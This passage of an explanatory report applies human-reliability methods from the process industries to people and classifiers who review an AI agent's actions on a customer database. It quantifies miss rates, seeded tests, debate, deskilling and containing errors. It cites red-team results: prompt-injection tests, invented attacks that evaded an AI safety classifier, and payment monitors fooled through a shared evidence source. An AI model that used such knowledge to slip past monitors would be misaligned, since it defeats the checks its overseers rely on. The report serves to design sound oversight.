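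The person missed 94.8 per cent of the cases that the classifier had missed, close to the 93.2 per cent that THERP predicts under high dependence. But the person caught only six of these cases, so the true share that people would catch could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. The dependence might therefore be only a little above moderate or close to complete.

Deference to the classifier probably does not explain the overlap, since the testers were answering ordinary permission prompts. Some commands may have looked harmless to both. In real use the overlap could be greater, because a reviewer who knows that a classifier has cleared a command has less reason to read it. She would also see far fewer harmful actions, and people miss more faults when faults are rare. In the customer database, only about one proposal in 4,500 would be harmful after the classifier's screening.

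Radpour (2026) is more optimistic in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. In Radpour's calculation, a laboratory researcher who spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70 per cent would together miss 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). This is correct only if their misses are independent. If they tended to overlook the same hazards, the joint miss rate could be as high as 20 per cent, in which case the AI would add nothing.

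Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, giving the example of people who defer uncritically to an AI's wrong output. But he expects an AI's errors to remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention when the AI only advises or audits, because it does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. Anthropic's counts support his main argument that an imperfect AI check can greatly improve on human checking, but not the assumption that the errors are independent. If they were, adding a person would have removed 13.6 per cent of the classifier's misses, but the measured figure was 5.2 per cent.

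### How much credit the process industries give to human response

Chemical plants and fuel depots also rely on people to prevent accidents, and their engineers limit how much protection they credit to those people. They express this protection as a risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the chance that the safeguard fails when needed. Someone who fails to respond to one alarm in ten provides a factor of 10.

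HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* divides the alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes. In the lower class, the alarm and the operator's response together may count as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. For any larger reduction, HSE treats them as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a separate engineering standard, IEC 61511.

Even in the lower class, whoever claims the factor should document the required response, show that the operator has enough time, and provide training, according to advice published with the standard and quoted in the Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012). The claim also covers the whole safeguard, including the sensor, the alarm and the control the operator uses. If the equipment fails 5 per cent of the time and the operator misses 10 per cent of the alarms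 she receives, the safeguard fails 14.5 per cent of the time, which gives a factor of 6.9.

In Anthropic's test, the human approval check had a factor of 1/0.864, or about 1.16. The classifier had a factor of 9.1, and the two together had a factor of 9.6. The HEART estimate for the database reviewer corresponds to a factor of 3.6, so all of these are below 10. An approver also has a harder job than an operator responding to an alarm, because she must find the one harmful proposal among 500 without any signal pointing to it.

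*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), written by an engineer at HSE's laboratory, explains when the regulator gives no credit for an operator as a safeguard. It discusses layer of protection analysis, in which engineers estimate how often an accident would happen despite the safeguards and compare the result with a target. Each safeguard must be independent of the others and of whatever started the problem. It must also be complete, meaning that somebody detects the hazard, decides what to do and does it. The company must be able to prove all this with records. HSE rejects the claim if the operator depends on the same sensor as the ordinary control system, operates equipment that belongs to another safeguard, or has other demands on her time.

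The database reviewer would struggle to pass. If she relies on the agent's own summary of what it is about to do, that is like relying on the control system's sensor. She has nearly 480 proposals a day to review, which limits the time she can spend on each. If the company keeps only her approvals and rejections, it has no record of how many harmful actions she missed.

Chambers also reports that many companies made optimistic claims about operators in the studies they submitted, used data from unrelated situations or considered operators without their equipment. They rarely analysed the task, and some assessors worked entirely from their desks and so did not know how operators did the job. He helped to assess these studies for British fuel depots after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield. Before the explosion, safety during tank filling there had depended on operators both to control the process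 and to catch problems. Companies later added an electromechanical safeguard as the last layer of protection.

### Objections to the tables

Different analysts can get different answers from the same method. HFIDTC says there is little published guidance on choosing the shares in HEART, and that analysts' approaches vary considerably. The International HRA Empirical Study, which compared analysts' predictions with the performance of crews in a nuclear simulator, also found disagreement between analysts. HSE warns that HEART needs expert application and is open to user error.

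The methods have some support, however. HFIDTC cites a test of HEART, THERP and a third method. The estimates of 23 of the 30 assessors correlated significantly with known error rates. This is evidence that most assessors could rank tasks by how error-prone they were. It is weaker evidence that their probabilities were right, since an assessor whose estimates were all ten times too low could still rank the tasks perfectly.

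HEART's evidence is also old, though its creator, Williams, re-examined it with Bell in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016). They went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their criteria for useful error data. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including the factor of 11 for time pressure. They kept some values because new evidence supported them, and others because they found nothing to challenge them, which is a weaker reason.

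They revised six conditions and added two, distraction (a factor of up to 4) and time of day (up to 2.4). People are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least at about three in the morning. If the database agent ran overnight, the full factor for time of day would raise the reviewer's estimated miss rate from 28 to 67 per cent.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has compiled newer data on human error that may improve these estimates, including tables on dependence and error recovery. But *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations. According to the Energy Institute, a simple task with an error probability of 0.0001 in the laboratory could have one of 0.1 under stress or distraction. It also says that adverse conditions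 such as inexperience and time pressure, when combined, probably raise the probability of error more than HEART's multiplication allows for.

Rare misjudgements are particularly hard to estimate because they may never be discovered. When the reviewer wrongly approves a closure after careful review, the record looks the same as that of a correct approval. The company learns of the error only if the customer complains, and it does not know how many similar cases have gone unreported, so it cannot count the errors or the opportunities for them.

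The Energy Institute considers the understanding gained during an analysis more valuable than the probability it produces. It warns that people tend to forget the assumptions behind the number over time and treat it as an accurate measure of risk. The analyst should keep the task type, the conditions and the shares beside the estimate wherever anyone uses it.

### Measuring the miss rate with seeded tests

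A company can avoid many of these problems by measuring its own reviewers. In a seeded test, someone plants a known fault in the real work and records whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment was a seeded test with one fault per person. The database company could insert a fake proposal to delete an active customer's history, set up so that approving it changes nothing.

When reviewers catch every seeded fault, an upper limit on their miss rate is simple to calculate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. A company that sees no misses in 300 tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one miss. The 95 per cent upper limit is approximately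 3/n.

To support the process industries' factor of 10, which needs a miss rate below 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need 29 tests without a miss, or 46 with no more than one. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty once misses occur. A reviewer who misses three of 30 seeded faults has a measured miss rate of 10 per cent, but at the same level of confidence the true rate could be as high as 24 per cent.

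The same arithmetic applies to drills for stopping the system. A company that rehearses a stop once a month would need nearly two and a half years without a failed drill to claim with 95 per cent confidence that stops fail less than one time in ten.

Seeding faults has an advantage over estimating missed faults from real work, because the company knows how many there were to find. To estimate missed faults from real work, a company could adapt the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which is to mark some, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. With two checks, the company would multiply the numbers of faults each caught and divide by the number both caught. For Anthropic's counts, this gives 143 × 937 / 137, or 978 dangerous commands. The person and the classifier caught 943 between them, so the method implies that both missed 35, when the true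 number was 110. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the checks miss faults independently, and these two tended to miss the same commands.

One difficulty with seeded tests is choosing how many harmful proposals to insert. If the database company inserted 300 in one month, harmful proposals would be about 15 times as common as usual. Reviewers find common faults more easily than rare ones, so the test would overstate the share they usually catch. Inserting 25 a month would slightly more than double the usual rate, but it would take a year to reach 300, and the agent might change several times in that time.

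The tests also have to be independent. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could make it harm its user. None of 720 attacks, made up of 72 scenarios run ten times each, succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But if repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the result is closer to 72 tests, and the upper limit on the success rate for new scenarios is about 4 per cent. Similarly, 300 seeded deletions copied from ten templates provide little evidence about an eleventh kind.

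As with checks of graders against known answers, even a long run of successes is evidence only about faults like those tested. Suppose the seeds represent 80 per cent of the harmful actions that the database agent proposes, and the reviewer misses 1 per cent of these. The other 20 per cent involve records that her screen does not show, and she misses all of them. Her overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100, or about 21 per cent. The seeds should therefore include faults that customers have reported, faults found by someone with access to every database, and the errors listed at the start of the analysis.

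A seeded fault also becomes less useful as a test once the people responsible for the check have seen it, because they can learn to catch that fault without getting better at catching others. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem when another outside firm, Apollo Research, tested its classifier with invented attacks. After Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against the attacks it was shown, Apollo tested it again on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. In this set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses and were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

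The database company should likewise use new seeds after training its reviewers, and report results separately for each kind of fault and each time of day. An average over 300 tests could hide a reviewer who catches every bad merge but misses most bad closures, or a team that does well in the afternoon and badly at night.

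## Reducing errors and limiting the harm from those that remain

An organisation that has estimated its reviewers' miss rate can try to lower it, and can also make each miss less harmful. For both, a good guide is ISO/IEC's order of preference, which is to remove the hazard first, then add guards, and rely on instructions only for what is left. For example, an agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them even when a reviewer's attention lapses.

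### Removing decisions before improving them

The company with the customer database should first ask whether the agent needs to delete anything. Dormant accounts cost little to store, so the agent could hide them from the staff's ordinary view instead of closing them. It could also merge two records by linking them and keeping both originals. If 8 of the 20 harmful proposals each month are deletions, removing the agent's permission to delete prevents all eight without anyone having to recognise them. If the law requires the company to erase some old records, a scheduled program with a fixed rule can do that.

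A technical barrier can stop some of the other 12. Before closing an account, the database could search all the company's systems, including those the reviewer cannot see, and block the closure if it finds an order, payment or complaint from the past three years. If this and similar rules block six harmful actions a month, the reviewer, at a miss rate of 50 per cent, lets through three instead of ten, even though she is no better at spotting them. But rules block only the kinds of harm that somebody anticipated, and an engineer who leaves one system out of the search creates a latent condition.

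Instructions and training come last. The company should still tell the reviewer that schools order by post, but this helps only if she remembers it when a school's account comes up, perhaps 400 proposals into her day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends teaching reviewers which errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. The calculations below start again from the original 20 harmful proposals to show the effect of each further measure on its own.

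### Changing how reviewers decide

Reviewers with fewer decisions to make can think harder about each. Claude Code's users seem to do this, rejecting 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. For the database, one screen could show every record of a business customer before and after 30 merges, so that the reviewer would see a bad combined result they might miss when approving each merge separately. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes requiring review at checkpoints chosen in advance and letting routine work proceed within set limits. But reviewers can miss a bad change in a long batch.

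Checking every item separately can be tiring and ineffective. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about checking for the AI's known weaknesses and reviewing borderline marks. Some also favoured answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a poor way to find errors. These are participants' impressions and do not show which approach catches the most mistakes.

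Reviewers can also be asked to decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot anchor their judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who received advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make an initial decision before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they still followed it too often. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

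The database reviewer would have to look at an account and decide whether to close it before seeing the agent's proposal. She does not have time to do this 480 times a day, so the company should reserve it for large or irreversible changes and a random sample of the rest. She can also become attached to her first judgement and reject good advice.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, asking reviewers to reason explicitly before a high-stakes approval, for example by saying what assumption it rests on or what evidence would change their mind. The obvious risk is that a hurried reviewer will paraphrase the agent's summary. The company can make that harder by asking for a fact from outside the summary, such as the date of the customer's last order.

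An experiment with a programming agent suggests why the kind of evidence reviewers look for matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some of the agent's code contained faults that the visible tests did not detect. According to a summary by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the 36 participants confidently missed such faults because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could show the code was wrong. A reviewer can likewise approve code for a sincere reason, such as "all tests passed", that has little bearing on the fault.

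A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers make different errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of about five raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time. If five raters had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual figure was lower because many raters got the same sentences wrong.

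The database company should therefore show the second reader different records and hide the first reader's decision. It also needs a rule for disagreements. If either reader can block an action, and each independently rejects 1 per cent of harmless proposals, false stops rise from about 100 a month to about 199.

### Making rare faults less rare

Real threats are rare, so airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. This seeded test also changes how screeners work, because targets become more common and screeners learn at once whether they caught the false weapon.

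The signal detection model from the section on reviewing shows how large the effect could be. With d at 2 and all errors weighted equally, a reviewer catches less than 2 per cent of harmful proposals when one proposal in 500 is harmful. If the company adds 184 fake harmful proposals a month, one in 50 is harmful. The best threshold then falls from 3.1 to 1.9, and she catches 17 per cent of harmful proposals, with about 16 false stops a month. Her workload grows by less than 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that she adjusts fully to the new frequency, which real reviewers may not do. In the baggage experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short periods with frequent targets and feedback also raised both correct detections and false alarms.

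A company that uses seeds this way should maintain the same rate permanently and keep changing the seeds. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures like this are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge employees' performance. They suggest that a missed seed could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

### Limiting the reviewer's workload

Enforced breaks, task rotation and shared shifts have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice their own fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the rejection rate was lower late in a session, which is a reason to try these measures, but the test does not show how long breaks should be or how well they would work.

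Limiting a reviewer's hours does little if the agent can fill them with more and more proposals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more. Suppose the database company decides that a proper check takes three minutes. A reviewer with 168 working hours a month can then check 3,360 proposals, about a third of what the agent produces. The company must hire two more reviewers, slow the agent down, or choose which third the reviewer checks.

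That choice depends on whether the agent's mistakes are easy to separate from its good work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, studied 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury soon after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and assumed a person would review the rest. They chose the threshold using 375 cases and tested it on another 375.

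Two systems of nearly equal accuracy needed different amounts of review to reach 76 per cent correct. GPT-5.4, which was right 72.8 per cent of the time on its own, needed review of 39.2 per cent of its cases, while Sonnet 5, which was right 72.5 per cent of the time, needed review of 29.6 per cent. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

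In an invented example, two agents each answer 725 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a person who is right 90 per cent of the time reviews the 300 answers in which each agent is least confident. The first agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so about 508 of its 700 unreviewed answers are correct. The reviewer gets 270 of the other 300 right, for a total of 778. The second agent's errors are concentrated where its confidence is low, so only 150 of the 300 reviewed answers were correct before review. Its 700 unreviewed answers include 575 correct ones, and the reviewer's 270 bring the total to 845.

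Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, and no clinician reviewed any cases in their study. If the reviewer in the example were right only 60 per cent of the time, the second total would fall from 845 to 755. An organisation should therefore measure its own reviewers' accuracy before it relies on a figure like 29.6 per cent. Selecting cases by confidence also fails when an agent is confident and wrong. If the database agent has no access to the orders and so labels an active account dormant with high confidence, the reviewer will never see the proposal.

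*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) found that stricter rules for involving a person led to more cases being completed safely, but also to more human work. To find out what its own threshold misses, the database company should send the reviewer a small random sample of the proposals it would otherwise accept without review.

### Help from another AI

A second AI can point out faults in the work, or two AIs can argue for opposite answers while a person judges between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the second method, called debate, in 2018. They hoped it would be easier for a person to see which side was right than to answer the question without help.

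By 2024, tests of AI assistance for human judges had produced promising but mixed results. Critiques written by a model helped people find faults in summaries and computer code, although the model sometimes invented faults. Jain and colleagues note that one such critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer directly.

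In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and half also had the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues advise comparing any such method with accepting all the model's answers.

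Jain and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between an AI and people. The AI checked 1,918 sentences, and people rated the 280 it was least confident about.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a majority of people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

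The raters' accuracy depended heavily on what they saw. The search results and quotations raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Accuracy rose mainly where the AI's own verdict was right, and showed no sign of falling where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

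The last row of the table probably overstates the benefit of the evidence. The assisted ratings came later than the unassisted ones, when some raters may have had more practice. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent over the full set. Combining the AI with unassisted people now gave 90.3 per cent. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company should therefore retest its review aids as its reviewers gain experience.

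The newest results on debate with human judges are more encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half had been selected to start with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. It did not improve when one AI argued for one answer unopposed.

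This supports the idea that opposition helps people correct themselves, but after the debate people were still right only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3 per cent accuracy. When AI models served as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse. Replacing the human judge with a model may therefore remove the benefit.

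### When the helper cannot find the error

An AI helper adds little if it makes the same errors as the system it checks. Suppose the database agent and its critic both read a copy of the order history that stopped updating in June. The agent proposes closing an account that placed an order in August, and the critic confirms that there are no recent orders. A critic from another company would not help, because the error is in the data. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence that they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4 per cent.

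An AI helper also makes errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between two research designs that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many flaws, and their choices depended partly on which design came first. Real proposals are harder to judge because there is no sound version to compare them with.

A helper can be more useful if it looks for evidence that the agent has ignored. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72 per cent, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. They concluded that an independent reader of this unused evidence could have found the error in 74 per cent of the runs. But a language model made these judgements from the records, no human checked them, and nobody re-ran the agents with such a reader.

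Some arguments are too long for a person to check even with an opponent's help. Suppose an agent justifies a software change with 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the reviewer has time to check ten. If she picks them at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding the bad step. An opponent that knows which step is wrong can point to it, so that she has to check only one, but an opponent that merely suspects an error does not improve her chances. Researchers call such arguments "obfuscated", and Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work on debate rules designed to limit them.

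This problem may grow as the systems under review improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

Many of these measures send easy cases to a machine and leave the hard ones to people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this makes the remaining human job harder. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave them the tasks they do not know how to automate. Operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. This requires skills that fade without use and an up-to-date picture of the process, which is hard to keep when they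 are not running it themselves. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills from years of manual work that their successors will not have done.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority of raters was right on 80.6 per cent of all sentences, but only 71.3 per cent of those the AI found hard. A company that measures its reviewers on ordinary cases and then gives them only the difficult ones will therefore overestimate how well they will do.

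The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

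The fall may mean that doctors had come to rely on the highlighting, but the study was observational, so other changes could explain some or all of it. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may find less. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier rate without it. Loss of skill alone would not explain that unless the AI was of little use, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and the study cannot show what happens to trainees or whether skills recover.

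Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Jain and colleagues' raters improved while still researching and judging sentences themselves, which is a reason not to treat this decline as inevitable. The danger is greater in a job that consists of approving finished work.

The usual remedy is regular practice without the system. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* compares this practice to pilots flying without autopilot and says institutions should require it. The database reviewer could handle 50 accounts every Friday with the agent's proposals hidden. If the accounts came from the ordinary queue, she would get one with a harmful proposal only about once in ten weeks, so the company should add difficult past cases. Even then, she cannot practise for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

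### Containing the errors that pass

The classifier and the reviewer together would let through about 2.1 harmful changes a month, at the rates measured in Anthropic's test. If the company can undo 90 per cent of these in time, about 0.2 a month would remain, or about five every two years.

That figure assumes somebody notices the harm while the undo is still available. The share undone is the chance of noticing in time multiplied by the chance that the undo works, so 90 per cent requires roughly 95 per cent for each. If people notice only half of the harmful changes in time, 1.1 a month remain. Late discovery is likely, because changes that got past two checks probably look harmless. A customer who orders once a year, at a random time, has only an 8 per cent chance of ordering within 30 days of a wrongful closure. Extending the undo period to 13 months would cover a whole year's orders and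 require only some extra storage.

The company can also delay each change and notify the people it affects. If the agent emails customers a week before closing their accounts, they can object using facts that neither the reviewer nor the classifier has. Without a notice, the delay gives people more time to catch a mistake but no new reason to look for one. The notice won't reach a customer whose email address the agent has already replaced with a wrong one.

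An undo function should be tested on everything the agent can change. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in something like the plan or the task description, so the restored agent would have made the same error. The runs were mostly question answering and programming in isolated environments. Actions in outside systems are even harder to undo, because resetting the agent's memory does not recall a message it has already sent.

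Trying to recover from an error can cause more harm. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, an agent carried out an action but did not receive the confirmation, and a simple retry repeated the action's external effects in 53 per cent of trials. At the database company, a retry like this could refund the same customer twice. A standard protection gives each requested change a unique key, so that the receiving system can ignore repeats. In another benchmark, this cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent.

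Limits on amount and scope restrict the damage even if nobody notices it quickly. In the earlier example of a faulty batch, the agent changed 960 records in the 16 minutes before someone stopped it. If the database had blocked any batch from changing more than 100 records without a second approval, the damage would have stopped at 100. The limit should be set in the database, where the agent cannot alter it, and people should not be able to raise it permanently to handle a temporary increase in work.

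The system also needs a safe default for when nobody answers. In the customer database, an unanswered proposal should expire and leave the record unchanged, since keeping a duplicate for another week does little harm. The agent should then recheck the account, because the facts may have changed. Doing nothing is not always safe, as the Three Mile Island accident showed, so each kind of action needs its own default.

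The same reasoning supports releasing new versions of the agent in stages. Suppose 5 per cent of a faulty version's changes are harmful. In full use it would make 500 harmful changes a month, but a first stage of 100 changes would include only about five. If staff have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each harmful change before the next stage, each of the 100 changes has a 1 per cent chance of being both harmful and noticed. The chance that staff notice at least one is therefore 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and waiting longer before the next stage would raise it. Staff also need a measure that would reveal the fault, which OpenAI lacked in its small trial of the GPT-4o update.

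### Harm that these limits do not reach

Some actions cannot be reversed. If the agent emails one customer's order history to another, the company cannot undo the disclosure. Restoring a record may also fail to win back a customer lost because of the error, such as a school that has found another supplier. Advance checks should therefore concentrate on the few actions like these, and reviewers can make time for them by spending less on reversible changes.

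Harm may appear only after the undo period has ended, the staged release has finished and, sometimes, the employees who remember how the system worked have left. A company can keep old copies of its records for longer and check a sample of last year's changes, but by then it may have based many decisions on the wrong data.

Many small changes can add up to serious harm without triggering any limit. Suppose the agent tidies addresses by removing flat numbers, so that "Flat 12, 40 Mill Road" becomes "40 Mill Road". Each change affects one record, looks like an improvement and is easy to reverse, but after 3,000 of them, parcels are going astray. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time is unlikely to spot the pattern, but someone who compares the share of addresses with a flat number from month to month would see it fall. The company can set limits on such totals as well as on single actions,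 but only if someone has identified the right total to watch.

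## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the company with the customer database has followed the advice so far. A classifier and a reviewer check the agent's proposals, and staff can undo 90 per cent of the harmful changes that get past both. That leaves about 2.5 harmful changes a year that nobody can repair. The company now has to decide whether to accept that risk, spend more on reducing it, or switch the agent off. Engineers who run chemical plants or make medical devices face similar decisions and have published rules for making them.

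### The British test

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, except in special circumstances. A broadly acceptable risk is about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of a benefit, such as jobs or electricity. They do so on the understanding that someone has assessed the risks properly, reviews them periodically, and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

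HSE suggests boundaries for risks of death.

| Boundary | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable below this, for any individual | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for a member of the public exposed "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |

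These are guidelines, and HSE says the limits for individuals rarely decide a case because most British industries do much better than the limits require. In 1999/2000, for example, the annual risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000. That is well inside the tolerable region, so in practice a building firm has to consider whether it could reasonably do more.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment that defines "reasonably practicable". A business owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice is somewhat greater than the benefit. HSE also quotes a judgment that cost should carry less weight as the risk increases.

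An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for this factor. Its nuclear directorate used a rule of thumb from a 1987 inquiry, with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE does not accept such a calculation as the only argument that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or as a reason to fall short of established good practice.

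### One measure at two prices

British law applies this test to health and safety, so a company that uses it for lost customer records is borrowing the method. If each irrecoverable error costs 50,000 euros, the expected loss at 2.5 errors a year is 125,000 euros. A further check would halve this, saving 62,500 euros a year.

If the check costs 90,000 euros a year, its cost is 1.44 times its benefit. An ordinary investor would not pay for it, but with a disproportion factor of 2 the company has to pay for it. At 900,000 euros a year, the ratio is 14.4, which is above even the factor of 10, so the company may decline.

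That calculation treats all losses alike. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* counts only harm to people and the environment as a benefit of prevention, and subtracts the company's own savings from the cost. Suppose that, of each 50,000 euros, customers lose 30,000 and the company loses 20,000. Preventing 1.25 errors a year then spares customers 37,500 euros and the company 25,000. The ratio for the cheaper check is

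(90,000 − 25,000) / 37,500 = 1.7,

and for the dearer one it is 23. The decisions stay the same.

HSE usually expects anyone who rejects a measure on grounds of cost to show how the result would change if the inputs were wrong. The figure of 2.5 errors assumes that people notice 95 per cent of the harmful changes in time to undo them. If they notice only half, about 13 errors a year are irrecoverable, and the ratio for the more expensive check falls from 23 to 3.9, which is still above 3 but well below 10. Before the company rejects that check, it should find out what share of the harmful changes its staff notice in time.

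### Weighing the risk against the benefit

Under the ALARP test, a company compares the cost of a safety measure with the risk it removes. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, a manufacturer may also compare the remaining risk with the benefit to patients.

The manufacturer first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, since the standard contains no numerical limits. After adding protective measures, it checks each residual risk against those criteria. If a risk does not meet them and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, it may still accept the risk if evidence shows that the benefits of the device's intended use outweigh it. The manufacturer then weighs the overall residual risk against those benefits. It must also tell users about significant remaining risks and keep collecting information once the device is on the market.

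The overall judgement matters because several small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose the database company will accept up to one irrecoverable error a year of each kind, and expects 0.9 from wrongful closures, 0.8 from bad merges and 0.8 from address changes. Each kind is within its limit, but the company still has to decide whether a total of 2.5 a year is acceptable.

A patient who accepts the risk of a medical device usually also gets the benefit, and can often refuse the device. But the customers in the database bear most of the loss from the agent's errors, while the company gets most of the savings from using the agent.

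### Where the calculation strains

These methods need a probability, which for human oversight is often little better than a guess. HSE's checklist gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, preventing it over 25 years is worth £9,283. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

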